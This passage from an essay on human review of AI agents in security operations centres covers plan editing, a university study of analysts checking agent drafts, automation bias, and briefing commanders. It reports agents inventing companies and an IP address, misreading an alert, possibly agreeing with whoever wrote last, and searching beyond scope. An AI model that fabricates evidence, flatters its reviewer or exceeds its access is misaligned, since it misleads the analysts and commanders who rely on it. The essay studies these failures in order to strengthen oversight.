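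Editing helped with one flawed plan, in which a step contained two actions and the agent had been performing only one. It raised the agent's success rate on this task from zero to 10–13%. But the three plans that were already perfect got worse on average, and in one of these tasks, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and it didn't help participants judge whether a plan deserved their trust.

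Intervening during execution was more useful in the itinerary task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3–6% without intervention and 22–23% with it. Participants could correct this choice only after seeing it, so editing the plan beforehand would not have been enough. The participants weren't security analysts, and experts would probably damage fewer good plans. Even so, a SOC should allow analysts who see nothing wrong with a plan to run it unedited and step in later.

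For long searches, being able to stop the agent may matter more than approving its plan. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user interrupt a search, redirect it and continue from the earlier results. In the demonstration, a recruiter is looking for the founders of a group of start-ups. She sees that the agent is searching at random, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later she notices error messages, checks the list and discovers that the agent has invented some of the companies. She attaches the original list to her next message and orders the agent to follow it strictly.

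Fifteen frequent users of research agents rated the system's steering 4.40 out of 5 on average, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether redirected searches led to better answers. One participant wanted to delete earlier material from the agent's context. This would be useful after an error like the invented companies, because the false names would otherwise remain in the context as the agent continued. Vannevar Labs, a defence company that sells agents for military users, describes similar controls in *Designing AI Agents for the Warfighter* (2025). It says operators can edit an agent's output in place, trace its claims and redirect its work, but it gives no results.

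### When the second answer is worse than the first

An agent that can still see its first answer may just look for more support for it. The remedy is a new session that contains the records and the question but not the earlier reasoning. If the analyst suspects that the first search was badly designed, even the records can mislead, and the new session should start from the original alert. But a new session with the same model doesn't give a fully independent opinion, and it may miss the same attack, as all five ALERT-BENCH agents sometimes did.

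An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by adopting the analyst's suggestion without finding anything new. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) compared research agents that had been given different information about their users. The final recommendations clearly differed between users, although the research behind them was largely the same. A verdict on an intrusion shouldn't change with the reader in this way, though advice about a purchase probably should.

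If the analyst writes "I think it was just the clerk", the agent may run the same searches and agree in its next draft. The analyst should therefore name both explanations in the order without saying which one they prefer. In an important case, the analyst could open a separate branch for each explanation and see which branch finds records that the other explanation can't account for.

Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updates between a human and an agent may increase their misunderstandings instead of correcting them. They offer this as an argument for future research to test, but it is a good reason to keep every version of a finding in a permanent record such as AIDA's ledger. The software can then list what changed between versions. For the payroll case, the list might look like this:

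| | 08:10 | 08:40 | 09:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened? | Which device had 10.4.7.22 at 02:14? | Was it the clerk or an intruder? |
| Records added | Login; address table read at 08:05 | Address log for 02:14 | Badge, firewall and month-end records |
| Conclusions withdrawn | None | The login came from L-207 | The clerk never works at night |
| Verdict | Malicious | Uncertain | Uncertain |
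| Recommendation | Disconnect L-207, reset the password | Speak to the clerk | Read the laptop's log when it reconnects |

The verdict is the same at 08:40 and 09:30, but the evidence for an innocent explanation is much stronger by 09:30. An analyst who compared only the verdicts would miss this. Software should also flag cases where the verdict changes but the records don't. The agent may have a good reason, such as a corrected inference, or it may only have agreed with the last person who wrote to it. Like the tool record, the list should come from ordinary software rather than from the model.

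More rounds don't necessarily mean more scrutiny. In the laboratory study of plan repair, He and colleagues found that participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible output without verifying it. After several rounds, a second analyst seeing the list of changes for the first time may notice more than the analyst who wrote the orders.

An agent can also search beyond its scope. A search for who used the laptop could extend to the clerk's email or the badge records of everyone on the same floor, and on a military network the next server may belong to an owner who never agreed to the search. A written constraint helps, but a model can misinterpret it or stop following it during a long run. The SOC should enforce the limit by giving the agent's account read access only to the systems and periods that the order covers. The analyst then has to grant more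 access to widen the search, and the record will show who granted it and when.

Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting a log or locking an account, but it doesn't prevent disclosure. An agent that uploads a suspicious payroll file to a public scanning service discloses its contents and may alert the attacker. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents that use the web, classes uploading a file as always irreversible and asks the user to approve it. It allows harmless actions such as scrolling and uses a language model to decide whether doubtful ones, such as clicking a button, need approval. That model can make mistakes, so a SOC should block any action that an investigation never needs.

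## What analysts accept, change and catch when they review the agent's work

Drill-down, reweighting and retasking protect a commander only if busy analysts use them on real alerts. The best record of what analysts do comes from the university SOC, where they could choose whether to use the agent and filed every report under their own names.

### 108 tickets at a university

Banstola and colleagues spent about fourteen months in that SOC, and for the last four they let other analysts use the agent they had built. They then compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst finally filed for each of 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Each ticket records one alert and what the SOC decided about it.

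The agent ran on a computer inside the SOC, so no internal addresses or names left the network. It could choose only from a fixed set of lookups, none of which could change anything in the SOC's systems. A bad run therefore wasted time but did no other damage. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job. Six of them used the agent, and three of the six handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

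The researchers measured how much of each draft survived with a score that compares the words in the draft and the filed report, ignoring their order. A draft filed unchanged scores close to 100%. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it includes the same addresses and devices as the draft. Two researchers also classified what the analyst had done with each draft. Both classified the same 78 tickets separately and agreed on 99% of their decisions.

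### Content, verdict and recommendation

Analysts seldom edited a draft line by line. They reused at least 95% of the draft on 59 tickets and less than 75% on 28, with few cases in between. They kept all or part of the agent's content on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%).

The gap between the first figure and the other two comes mostly from small cuts. On 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. Analysts still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft on those tickets, compared with 97.2% on tickets where they kept the recommendation. When they deleted it, they accepted the agent's lookups and account of the evidence, cut the last few sentences, and often wrote a different verdict.

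The averages hide a large difference between kinds of draft. The counts in this table follow from the published totals.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious | Recommendation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts agreed with all 38 benign verdicts. On the other 70 tickets, they agreed with the verdict 34 times and kept the recommendation 36 times, about half in each case. Overall, they kept 69% of recommendations, but that figure is higher because it includes the benign drafts, which recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to delete.

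Analysts made 34 of the agent's verdicts milder and two more severe, and they never added an action that the agent hadn't proposed. Their review therefore worked almost entirely as a check on false alarms. If the agent wrongly called an attack benign on any of these tickets, no analyst corrected it.

Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so we can't tell from the study whether the agent was right all 38 times. The sample is also small. Even if an independent expert had confirmed every verdict, the agent's true error rate on such tickets could still be nearly 8%, at 95% confidence.

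### The tunnel alerts

Of the 26 alerts the agent called uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule. The rule fires when a device on the network contacts an address made of four common words followed by trycloudflare.com. The internet company Cloudflare gives these addresses to people who want to make a program on their own machine reachable from outside. Attackers use the same service to control machines they have broken into, and the alert text names one group that does.

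The agent found that the address fitted the pattern, but no database it could search would show whether the tunnel was harmless. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on this network and that it isn't unusual for them to set up tunnels. The agent reasoned soundly from the evidence it had, but it lacked what Banstola and colleagues call a base rate, meaning how often such alerts turn out to be harmless on this network.

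Holder and Wang wanted the senior analyst to supply this kind of knowledge, and it largely explains why analysts treat the agent's content and its verdict differently. The agent can do every lookup correctly and still fail to settle the question, while an analyst who has closed dozens of these alerts can settle it in seconds and has no reason to rewrite the lookups.

But an analyst can't use a base rate for tunnel alerts to identify the exception. Suppose each of the 15 had a 2% chance of being an intruder. Closing any one of them would be reasonable, yet the chance that at least one was an intruder would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Asking the device's owner would settle a case, but it may not be worth the effort for every student project.

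On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign; the researchers did not count deletions that ended in any other verdict. The analysts may well have had good reason to be more confident than the agent, but someone who reads the filed report later can't tell whether they found new evidence, relied on experience or just wanted a cleaner report. One extra sentence would fix this, such as "Closed because student tunnels are common on this network; we did not contact the owner." If investigators later find an intruder using a tunnel, they could use that sentence to identify which old tickets to reopen.

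The agent could also learn the base rate from its standing instructions, but a permanent rule would hide the exception, as the exclusions in SigmaHQ do. One analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's own domain was "not malicious". If that became a permanent rule, the agent would clear a hacked university server.

### When "benign" means "blocked"

On seven tickets, the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judge that the agent was clearly wrong on one of them and that either verdict was possible on the other six. In five of those six, the verdict depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a detection rule that marks its traffic as malicious.

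In four cases, the traffic came from outside and the firewall had already dropped it. The agent reported that the sending address had no bad reputation but still called the traffic malicious. The analysts saw that nothing had got through and closed the tickets as benign.

The agent seems to have judged whether somebody had attempted an attack, while the analysts judged whether the SOC had anything left to do, so both verdicts can be right. A SOC that wants to score its agent, or to count the attacks on its network for a commander, should record the two answers in separate fields. Otherwise its figures will omit attempted attacks that the firewall blocked.

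### The errors that analysts caught

In its draft on one of the tunnel alerts, the agent named as suspicious an address it had made up. The address had the right form, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real one, but it appeared in neither the alert nor the agent's search results. The analyst discovered this by asking the agent where the address had come from.

Asking that question is the easiest form of drill-down, and it worked. But the analyst had to think to ask, and analysts asked the agent to explain its method or source on only one of the 108 tickets. Software could check more reliably by searching the alert and the tool record for every address, domain name and file fingerprint in a draft, and flagging any that appear in neither.

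Such a check would have missed the one clear error among the seven disputed verdicts. A computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so a rule raised an alert, which included a link to a sample of that malware as background reading. The agent reported the sample as though it were on this computer, even though its own draft said it had found no sign of the program running there. An automatic comparison would have passed this claim because the sample's fingerprint was in the alert. A person had to understand the alert to see that the link was only documentation.

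Some other failures were easy to see. Twice the agent called a tool incorrectly and got an error. On five tickets it left fragments of its own instructions in the draft, which the analyst removed. On twelve tickets its searches for a device, a user or the contents of the traffic found nothing, and the analyst added the missing facts by hand. The made-up address was the only fabrication the researchers found when they compared the transcripts with the tool records. That is encouraging, although subtler misreadings of genuine records would be harder to spot.

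### How closely analysts checked

Analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. They most often demanded raw evidence (six times), followed by requests for a different format or length. They abandoned the draft and wrote their own report on 24% of those 17 tickets, compared with 7% of the rest. On 14 tickets they restarted the investigation, usually with different standing instructions.

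These figures understate how much the analysts checked, because an analyst who opens a log and finds that it agrees with the draft leaves no message. Screenshots are a better indication. On 51 tickets, the filed report contained at least one image that the agent hadn't captured, which suggests that the analyst had looked something up independently. We can't tell whether analysts did so on the other 57.

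The median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 7.6 minutes for one of the three main users, 9.9 for another and 20.6 for the third. This includes the agent's running time, so the first two probably spent only a few minutes reviewing its work on a typical ticket. All three said the agent saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues estimate the saving at 30% to 50%. The estimate relies on analysts' memories of working by hand, since nobody timed comparable tickets without the agent.

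#### Screenshots

In the first four weeks, analysts put 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the agent. They told the researchers that they always attached screenshots to their own reports and didn't want to rely on a written statement that a reputation service had flagged an address. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup.

On 28 May the researchers changed the software to save a screenshot of the relevant web page at each lookup. The language model worked only with text and couldn't have produced the screenshot, so an analyst could trust that the page was real. Median reuse of drafts rose from 50% before the change to 96.7% after it. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent for 47.9% of tickets.

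Only three tickets predate the screenshots, so the comparison of reuse means little. The growth in use is more convincing, particularly because it fits what analysts had said they needed, but they were also getting to know the tool during those weeks. A screenshot also proves less than it seems to. In the payroll case, an image of the address table at 08:05 would have looked sound, because the mistake was in the time of the query.

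#### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

| Standing instructions | Tickets | Median reuse of draft | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts trust the output more when they can shape the agent's behaviour. That may be true, but the middle row suggests a simpler explanation for much of the difference. The revised default changed only the report's layout, not the searches or the reasoning. If reuse can rise from about 70% to 94% with a new layout, it largely measures whether a draft looks like something the analyst would file. Analysts who took the trouble to write their own instructions were probably also the ones who liked the agent best.

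High reuse is therefore weak evidence that a draft was right, and it is no evidence at all that anybody checked it carefully.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have avoided the strange ones. They all worked at one university, whose mix of alerts differs from a bank's or an army's. The researchers also built the tool they were studying and kept changing it.

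These analysts were probably also more careful than others would be because they were experienced and used the agent at their own risk, without the SOC's official approval. Banstola and colleagues take the verdicts the analysts changed and the errors they caught as signs that overtrust was not a serious problem here, but wonder what would happen once management endorsed such a tool. By the final two weeks, one of the heaviest users was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

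The work was also tier 1 triage, in which most of the evidence comes from simple lookups. Analysts are harder to satisfy when the product is a full intelligence report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark based on the work of Microsoft's threat analysts. Language models had to sort 488 articles, search further sources and draft a report. None of the models produced reports that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind an attack.

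### Automation bias and accountability

In experiments on automation bias, researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a SOC, an analyst makes the first kind of error by disconnecting a laptop because of a mistaken draft, and the second by never looking at an attack the agent dismissed. The university study could reveal some errors of commission but was poorly suited to detecting omissions, because only the analysts who had read the drafts could have noticed them.

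Carelessness is only part of the reason analysts over-rely on the agent. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention, according to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). An analyst with forty open tickets has to check some things less than others, and the output of a tool that is usually right is an obvious thing to check less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with AI tools and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

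Accountability matters most for this division of labour, which relies on a senior analyst who checks the work because they will have to defend it. Experiments give this idea some support. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Wilkins cites this experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined the question with machines instead of other people.

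Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. Telling the pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they looked back through the results, so feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

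Pilots presumably already feel strongly responsible, so an experimenter's announcement can do little to increase that feeling. If so, an organisation can't make reviewers careful just by adding a signature box to a form. It also matters what reviewers are accountable for. An analyst whose manager counts closed tickets is accountable for speed, and checking the agent's work slows the analyst down.

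The tool itself may weaken an analyst's sense of responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warned designers of military systems that accountability could erode if a computer reduced its user's sense of moral responsibility. The university analysts were well placed to avoid this, because they signed each report and could not use official approval of the tool as an excuse.

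#### Changing the interface

The design of the review can also help. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the analysts' demand for screenshots, which let them confirm a lookup at a glance.

Another remedy is to have analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict. A SOC could show them the agent's records, ask for a provisional verdict, and only then reveal the agent's. Studies of other kinds of decision have found that this reduces over-reliance. The university agent did the reverse by including its verdict in the draft. Asking analysts to decide first adds time to every ticket, but the extra minute seems worthwhile for a finding that will reach a commander.

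### What practitioners fear

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. When asked to rate five risks, they rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, above invented facts and data leaks.

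They mostly blamed people and working conditions, such as inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion. They also mentioned that a coherent explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Some said that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. One SOC manager described how people might get into the habit of skipping reviews. They get good results from the tool, skip one review because it's easier, and then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over.

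The feedback that analysts get makes this account plausible. If the agent is right 98 times in 100, nearly every skipped review turns out fine, and the two mistakes may stay hidden for months if they were missed attacks. Analysts who learn from this experience will conclude that checking is a waste of time.

A few interviewees admitted they didn't always verify the output. Others described firm procedures, such as having experienced colleagues cross-check it or requiring two people to approve a new response plan. People tend to overstate their diligence in interviews, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, and the study probably attracted people interested in language models. It is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how often over-reliance leads to a missed attack.

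Most of those interviewed wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a human. But in the university results, analysts lowered the verdict on 34 of the 70 tickets where the agent's draft raised a concern. An analyst who does this every day may begin to lower verdicts by habit, and a more cautious agent would give them more verdicts to lower. The agent would then appear safer on a benchmark, but analysts in the SOC would give its warnings less weight.

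### Whether review improves the result

For a senior analyst's review to be useful, it has to correct more errors than it introduces:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors but wrongly change 3% of the correct verdicts. Review then reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.7%. If a better agent is wrong only 2% of the time and reviewers perform at the same rates, review raises the error rate from 2% to 3.7%.

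The formula weights all errors equally, which a SOC wouldn't. Correcting one missed intrusion could justify many mistaken escalations. But when the university analysts changed verdicts, they nearly always lowered them. Lowering a correct verdict may lead the SOC to close a case that was a real attack, so w is more worrying for these changes than it would be if all errors were equally harmful.

We don't know any of these three numbers for the university SOC. Most of the 34 lowered verdicts were probably corrections, and all of them could have been, but showing this would require an independent investigation.

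Other research doesn't fill the gap. Palmieri and colleagues surveyed 74 studies of AI in cyber investigations and in intelligence work based on public sources. They divided the applications into nine areas and found proposals for human oversight in five. They did not consider the oversight fully evaluated in any area, and none of the studies of agents had tested it empirically. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 studies of alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs. Banstola and colleagues' newer study is an advance because it shows what reviewers do with an agent's work, but it doesn't show whether the reviewed reports are more accurate than the drafts.

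There is some evidence that review can fail badly when an adversary has prepared the material. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ranade and colleagues in which ten professional threat hunters read both authentic threat reports and fakes written by a language model. They were as likely to judge the fakes true as the real ones. Ten people is a very small group, and they had only the text to go on. But the result suggests that expertise alone won't help a reviewer who sees only a well-written summary and can't trace it to its source.

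A SOC could estimate c by planting errors in some of the drafts for tickets whose answers are known, then mixing the whole set into the normal queue with the analysts' general consent. The errors should include a wrong time on a query, an invented address and an attack labelled benign, because a reviewer may catch some kinds more reliably than others. The SOC could estimate w from the unaltered drafts in the same set. Thurner and colleagues propose a related experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help.

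### Learning to review without doing the junior's work

The analysts who caught the university agent's mistakes had learned their job by doing these lookups themselves. The researchers restricted access to experienced people so that wrong information would be less likely to go unnoticed. The study therefore shows how an agent performs under reviewers who learned the work without one, and provides very little evidence about reviewers who have worked with an agent from their first day.

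Some practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed saw the same problem, arguing that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought such tools most useful to junior staff. One analyst expected skills to fade, as the ability to read a paper map has, and feared a generation of analysts who couldn't run a SOC without the model.

Juniors may also lose contact with the senior analysts who would have taught them. When a new analyst hands in a weak draft, the senior's questions teach them how to frame a problem, when to doubt a source and how to defend a conclusion. If the agent writes the first draft, those questions go to the agent. Intelligence work in general faces the same risk. Because the profession depends on somebody being willing to dissent, it is also a risk that analysts who all start from a model's draft may drift towards the most common interpretation.

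One engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study described this change as a benefit. Juniors in that SOC could ask a searchable assistant their questions, which left senior staff more time for important work. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the seniors gain time now but the SOC may struggle to replace them several years later.

#### Evidence on learning

There is little data on whether this is happening. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but had learned the least. If the same is true of security work, a junior who reads good drafts all day could become confident without learning to do the work well, and neither the junior nor the manager would necessarily notice.

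More favourable evidence comes from a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant, described by Ndichu and colleagues, in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant. Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the participants knew which group they were in, so the size of the gain is uncertain. More importantly, the trial measured novices' performance with the assistant and doesn't settle the worry about what they can do when it's wrong.

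The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made preparing new staff much faster. The system writes exercises for each skill level, so trainees can't memorise old answers, and the company awards badges to those who pass. This is one manager's report about a system built to teach. The same company could also use an agent built to close tickets, which would not have that purpose.

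One of the university analysts said the agent took away the boring steps and left more time to go deeper into a ticket. That could improve an analyst's judgement if the time goes into deeper investigation rather than closing more tickets. The improvement may also be more likely for analysts who already know what the boring steps involve.

No published study seems to have followed new analysts for long enough to show how early use of an agent affects their ability to investigate and review. A SOC with a regular intake, like the university's, could run one. Half of the new analysts would work by hand for their first six months and the other half with the agent. Both groups would then investigate the same tickets without the agent and review the same drafts containing planted errors. With perhaps ten recruits a year, one SOC would need several years or partner SOCs to get a clear answer.

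Until someone does this, giving the agent only to experienced analysts, as the university SOC did, is a sensible precaution, but it withholds the agent from the people it would speed up most. To keep more of that time saving, a SOC could let juniors use the agent's records from the start but hide its verdict until they had written their own, with a reason. Juniors would then practise judgement on every ticket, and a senior could spend the saved time on the cases where the junior and the agent disagreed.

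## Briefing the commander on results an agent produced

Once the senior analyst has checked and corrected the agent's draft, they have to present it to a commander who hasn't seen the records and may have only a few minutes to decide. In the reweighting example with groups A and B, the strongest evidence for A was an incident report whose writer never finished investigating.

The commander will probably start with "How do you know?" "The agent found it" doesn't answer this, because the commander wants to know where the information came from. "How sure are you?" covers both how likely group A is and how good the evidence is. The analyst has to answer "What else could explain it?" by naming group B and admitting that it might be a third group, and "What would change your mind?" by explaining what the report's writer could add.

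An agent is least prepared to answer the commander's question "What happens if we wait?" because the answer depends on facts that security logs don't contain, such as how long it takes to move staff or whether a supply convoy leaves at noon.

Commanders may also decide by recalling a similar situation rather than by comparing probabilities. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes research on how firefighters, racing drivers and surgeons decide under pressure. They recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and imagine how the same action would turn out this time. If a commander thinks this way, the analyst should point out how the current intrusion differs from the earlier one.

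### The standards for human analysts

US intelligence analysts already work under rules that cover most of these questions. The rules followed the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war and was badly wrong. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) counts that estimate among those that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring checks on the quality of analysis, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

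The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments dealt with an ombuds office and annual training, and the text doesn't mention AI. Four of its nine "tradecraft standards" matter most for a brief:

- **Sources.** Analysts have to identify their sources and describe what affects their quality, such as age, gaps, bias and possible deception.
- **Uncertainty.** They have to say how likely a judgement is, how confident they are in the basis for it, and why they are uncertain.
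- **Assumptions.** They have to keep information, assumptions and judgements apart, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
- **Alternatives.** They have to assess other plausible explanations and name the signs that would make one of them more or less likely.

Directive 203 also assigns a probability range to each likelihood term. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is separate from likelihood, since an analyst can judge something "very likely" on thin evidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" beside "likely" may not know which to act on.

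Its companion, ODNI's Directive 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires a numbered note for every source that a specific judgement depends on, with enough detail for a reader to find the source. The note should cite the most original source available. An analyst who follows this rule would cite the address log in the payroll case rather than the agent's summary of it, and would have a good chance of noticing that one incident report had copied another.

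Two provisions of Directive 206 suit work with agents particularly well. If a source is short-lived, such as a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. In a crisis, analysts can send out a product without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A SOC that adopts the second rule should still save the agent's queries and results immediately, because some logs are kept for less than 30 days.

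The directives bind US intelligence agencies. A company's SOC does not have to follow them, but they are still a useful checklist. *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) records a discussion of how companies, universities and allied governments apply such standards.

### Testing an agent's output against the standards

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, works out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards, those on assumptions and alternatives. The example is a surveillance report that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced three facts with a judgement. It would instead have to give the facts first, then say that they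 may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source for that interpretation. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool would have to revise everything that relied on the suspect being at the wheel.

These are criteria for testing a tool, and McMahon reports no test results. The table extends the exercise to all nine standards and to a junior analyst agent. The last column applies when nobody can trace how the agent reached its verdict.

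| Standard | What the agent can supply | What only the analyst can supply | What neither can supply if the reasoning is opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Age, origin and gaps of each record | A judgement of the writer's skill and motives | Which records produced the agent's verdict |
| Uncertainty | A likelihood calculated from stated weights | A confidence level that a person will defend | The basis for a bare score such as 0.95 |
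| Assumptions kept apart | Exact quotations and labelled inferences | Assumptions that nobody wrote down | Proof that the agent used the assumptions it listed |
| Alternatives | Other explanations, with evidence for and against | Suspects missing from the databases | Why the agent ranked one explanation lower |
| Relevance | A match with the command's list of essential systems | The decision the commander faces, and its deadline | – |
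| Clear argument | A readable draft | A check that each step follows | The agent's own argument |
| Changes explained | A list of new records and altered verdicts | Why the new records matter | Why a verdict changed when the records didn't |
| Accuracy | A definite verdict that someone can check later | Willingness to make a difficult call | – |
| Visual information | A timeline or map | A check that it doesn't look more certain than the evidence | – |

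An analyst can still brief the commander when the agent's reasoning is opaque. They can set aside the agent's verdict, build an argument from the records, and present that argument as their own. But they can't pass on the agent's score of 0.95 as though they knew what it meant.

An excellent record can justify believing an agent whose answers nobody can explain, when the truth comes out quickly enough to check those answers. A SOC may never learn which group was behind an intrusion, and without known answers it has no record of the agent's accuracy to rely on.

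### A weak brief and a defensible one

The wording of the brief depends on the analyst's earlier decisions. The probabilities in this table come from the arithmetic in the reweighting example.

| Version of the analysis | Probability of A | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| All three observations at full weight | 88% | Very likely |
| Incident report discounted | 67% | Likely |
| Incident report left out | 60% | Likely |
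| Full weight, with a third group that fits as well as A | 47% | Roughly even chance |
| Report discounted, with the same third group | 40% | Unlikely |

Doubt about a single report is enough to change "very likely" to "likely". In the last row, A would be "unlikely" on this scale despite being one of the two leading suspects, so when there are more than two suspects, the analyst should give each one's probability.

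The commander in the example will move staff to defend against A only if A is at least 75% likely. Since "likely" covers 55% to 80%, the commander can't tell from the word alone whether the finding meets that threshold. The directive requires the standard terms but doesn't forbid adding a number, and here the analyst should add one.

A weak brief might read:

> Our AI analysis found with high confidence that group A is very likely behind the intrusion. Three separate indicators support this. We recommend immediately moving staff to defend against group A.

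The first sentence mixes confidence with likelihood and uses the 88% figure from before the analyst discounted the report. Only the agent's draft supports it. The records contradict the second sentence, because the night-time activity favours B. Nothing in the file supports "immediately", since nobody has compared the consequences of moving staff with those of waiting.

A defensible version, given at 10:00, could take little more than a minute to read aloud. The times and staffing details are invented.

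> Group A is likely behind this intrusion, at about 67%, assuming that the attacker is either A or B. We have low confidence in this because it depends heavily on one unfinished incident report. The report names a remote-control tool that A favours, and the phishing email carried a kind of archive that A uses more often than B, but the intruder's working hours fit B better. If the report is sound, the figure for A rises to 88%, and without the report it falls to 60%. A third group could fit the evidence as well as A does, which would bring A down to about 40%. We recommend keeping staff where they are until 13:00, when we can ask the report's writer how they identified the tool. Waiting delays the defence against A by three hours, but in the meantime we can block password-protected archives, which both groups use. An AI agent found the records behind this assessment and proposed how much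 weight to give each one. I checked each record at its source and reduced the weight of the incident report.

| Sentence | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The saved calculation, with the starting odds and the past incidents from which the percentages come |
| 2 | The incident report, and the log entry giving the author, time and reason for the discount |
| 3 | The email and its attachment, the incident report, and the login times from the server |
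| 4 | The two what-if runs |
| 5 | The list of groups the agent considered, and the run with a third suspect |
| 6 | The commander's 75% threshold, and the writer's agreement to take a call |
| 7 | The operations staff's estimate for the move, and the IT department's confirmation that it can block the archives |
| 8 | The agent's tool record, the version of its instructions, and the analyst's notes |

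The agent could have drafted most of the first five sentences, but the analyst had to talk to people to write the sixth and seventh. If the writer proves at 13:00 that the tool was there, A passes the threshold and the commander can move the staff. The staff stay where they are if the writer admits to guessing, because A then falls short.

Even in the defensible version, the 67% looks more exact than it is, because the analyst chose how much to discount the report. Sentence 4 partly makes up for this by giving the results on either side of 67%.

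### How uncertainty gets lost

Few commanders hear the full brief. A deputy may turn the eight sentences into a slide that reads "Group A likely", and someone summarising the slide for a meeting may write only "Group A". Each person shortens the text for a reader with less time, and the reservations are the easiest part to cut. They can be lost even earlier, as in the university SOC, where analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from some tickets.

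Sherman Kent, who helped establish analysis as a profession at the CIA, describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* how his office drafted an estimate of a possible Soviet attack. The analysts had to decide how likely the attack was, then find wording that would give the reader exactly that judgement. A brief for a commander has to convey the analyst's judgement just as exactly, even after other people have shortened it.

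*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, recommends deliberately simplifying technical information about an AI model. Analysts would start with many technical measures, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. They would reduce these to two, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the standard British terms for likelihood and confidence in the final assessment.

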